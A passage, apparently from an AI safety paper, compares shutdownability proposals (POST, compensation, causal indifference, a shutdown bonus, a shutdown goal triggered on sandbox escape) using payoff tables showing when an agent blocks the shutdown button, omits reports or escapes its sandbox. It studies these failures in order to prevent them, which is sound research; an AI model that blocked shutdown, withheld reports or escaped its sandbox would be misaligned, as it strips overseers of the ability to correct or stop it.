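| With POST, equal weights | 6 / −1.7 / −0.2 | 6 / 7.2 / 8.7 |
| With compensation | 10 / −4.3 / −2.8 | 10 / 13.4 / 14.9 |
| With causal indifference | −3 / −5 / −2 | 17 / 15 / 18 |

Adding POST helps with overconfidence. If the agent becomes sure that all its work is worth 10 and that every press is a false alarm, the value learner alone chooses Block, but the combined agent still prefers Leave by 6 to 5. When its beliefs are correct, the combined agent also keeps writing its reports, because without them more long trajectories would be harmful. But POST doesn't protect against the sign error. An agent with that error thinks the overseer stops its most valuable work, so blocking raises the value it expects from a long trajectory. The compensation formula fails for the same reason.

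Causal indifference does protect a value learner from this mistake, because it stops the agent from treating a press as evidence about the work. The agent prefers Leave to Block whether its beliefs are right or wrong. But the agent loses a good reason to care about the press, so it chooses Omit even when its beliefs are correct. It would also give up nothing to repair the equipment that carries the request, while a value learner without causal indifference might give up a lot. If designers combine the two proposals, people have to maintain the button and insist on the reports themselves.

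POST and Hudson's bonus fit together more easily. POST leaves obedience to separate training, and a bonus for choosing to accept requests could produce that obedience. The agent receives the bonus, δ, whether or not a request comes, so the bonus adds the same amount to runs of every length and doesn't make the agent prefer a shorter one.

A final goal of shutdown contradicts both POST and indifference. POST forbids a preference for short trajectories, and compensation would cancel the value of being shut down, leaving the agent with no reason to do anything. The goal could still be a safeguard that takes effect if an agent with another task escapes its sandbox. Suppose the task is worth 10 inside the sandbox and would be worth 50 outside. If the agent escapes, its goal changes to shutdown, worth 1, and it receives a compensation of 9. It expects 10 either way, so even a slight disadvantage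 to escaping is enough to deter it. If it gets out by accident, it looks for the shutdown button, which designers can place just outside the sandbox, as Conitzer suggests.

This alarm works only if the agent recognises that it has escaped and can reach the button without harming anyone. It is also a poor fallback if training fails, because an agent that has learned an entirely different goal may lack both the compensation that keeps it inside and the wish to shut down once it is out.
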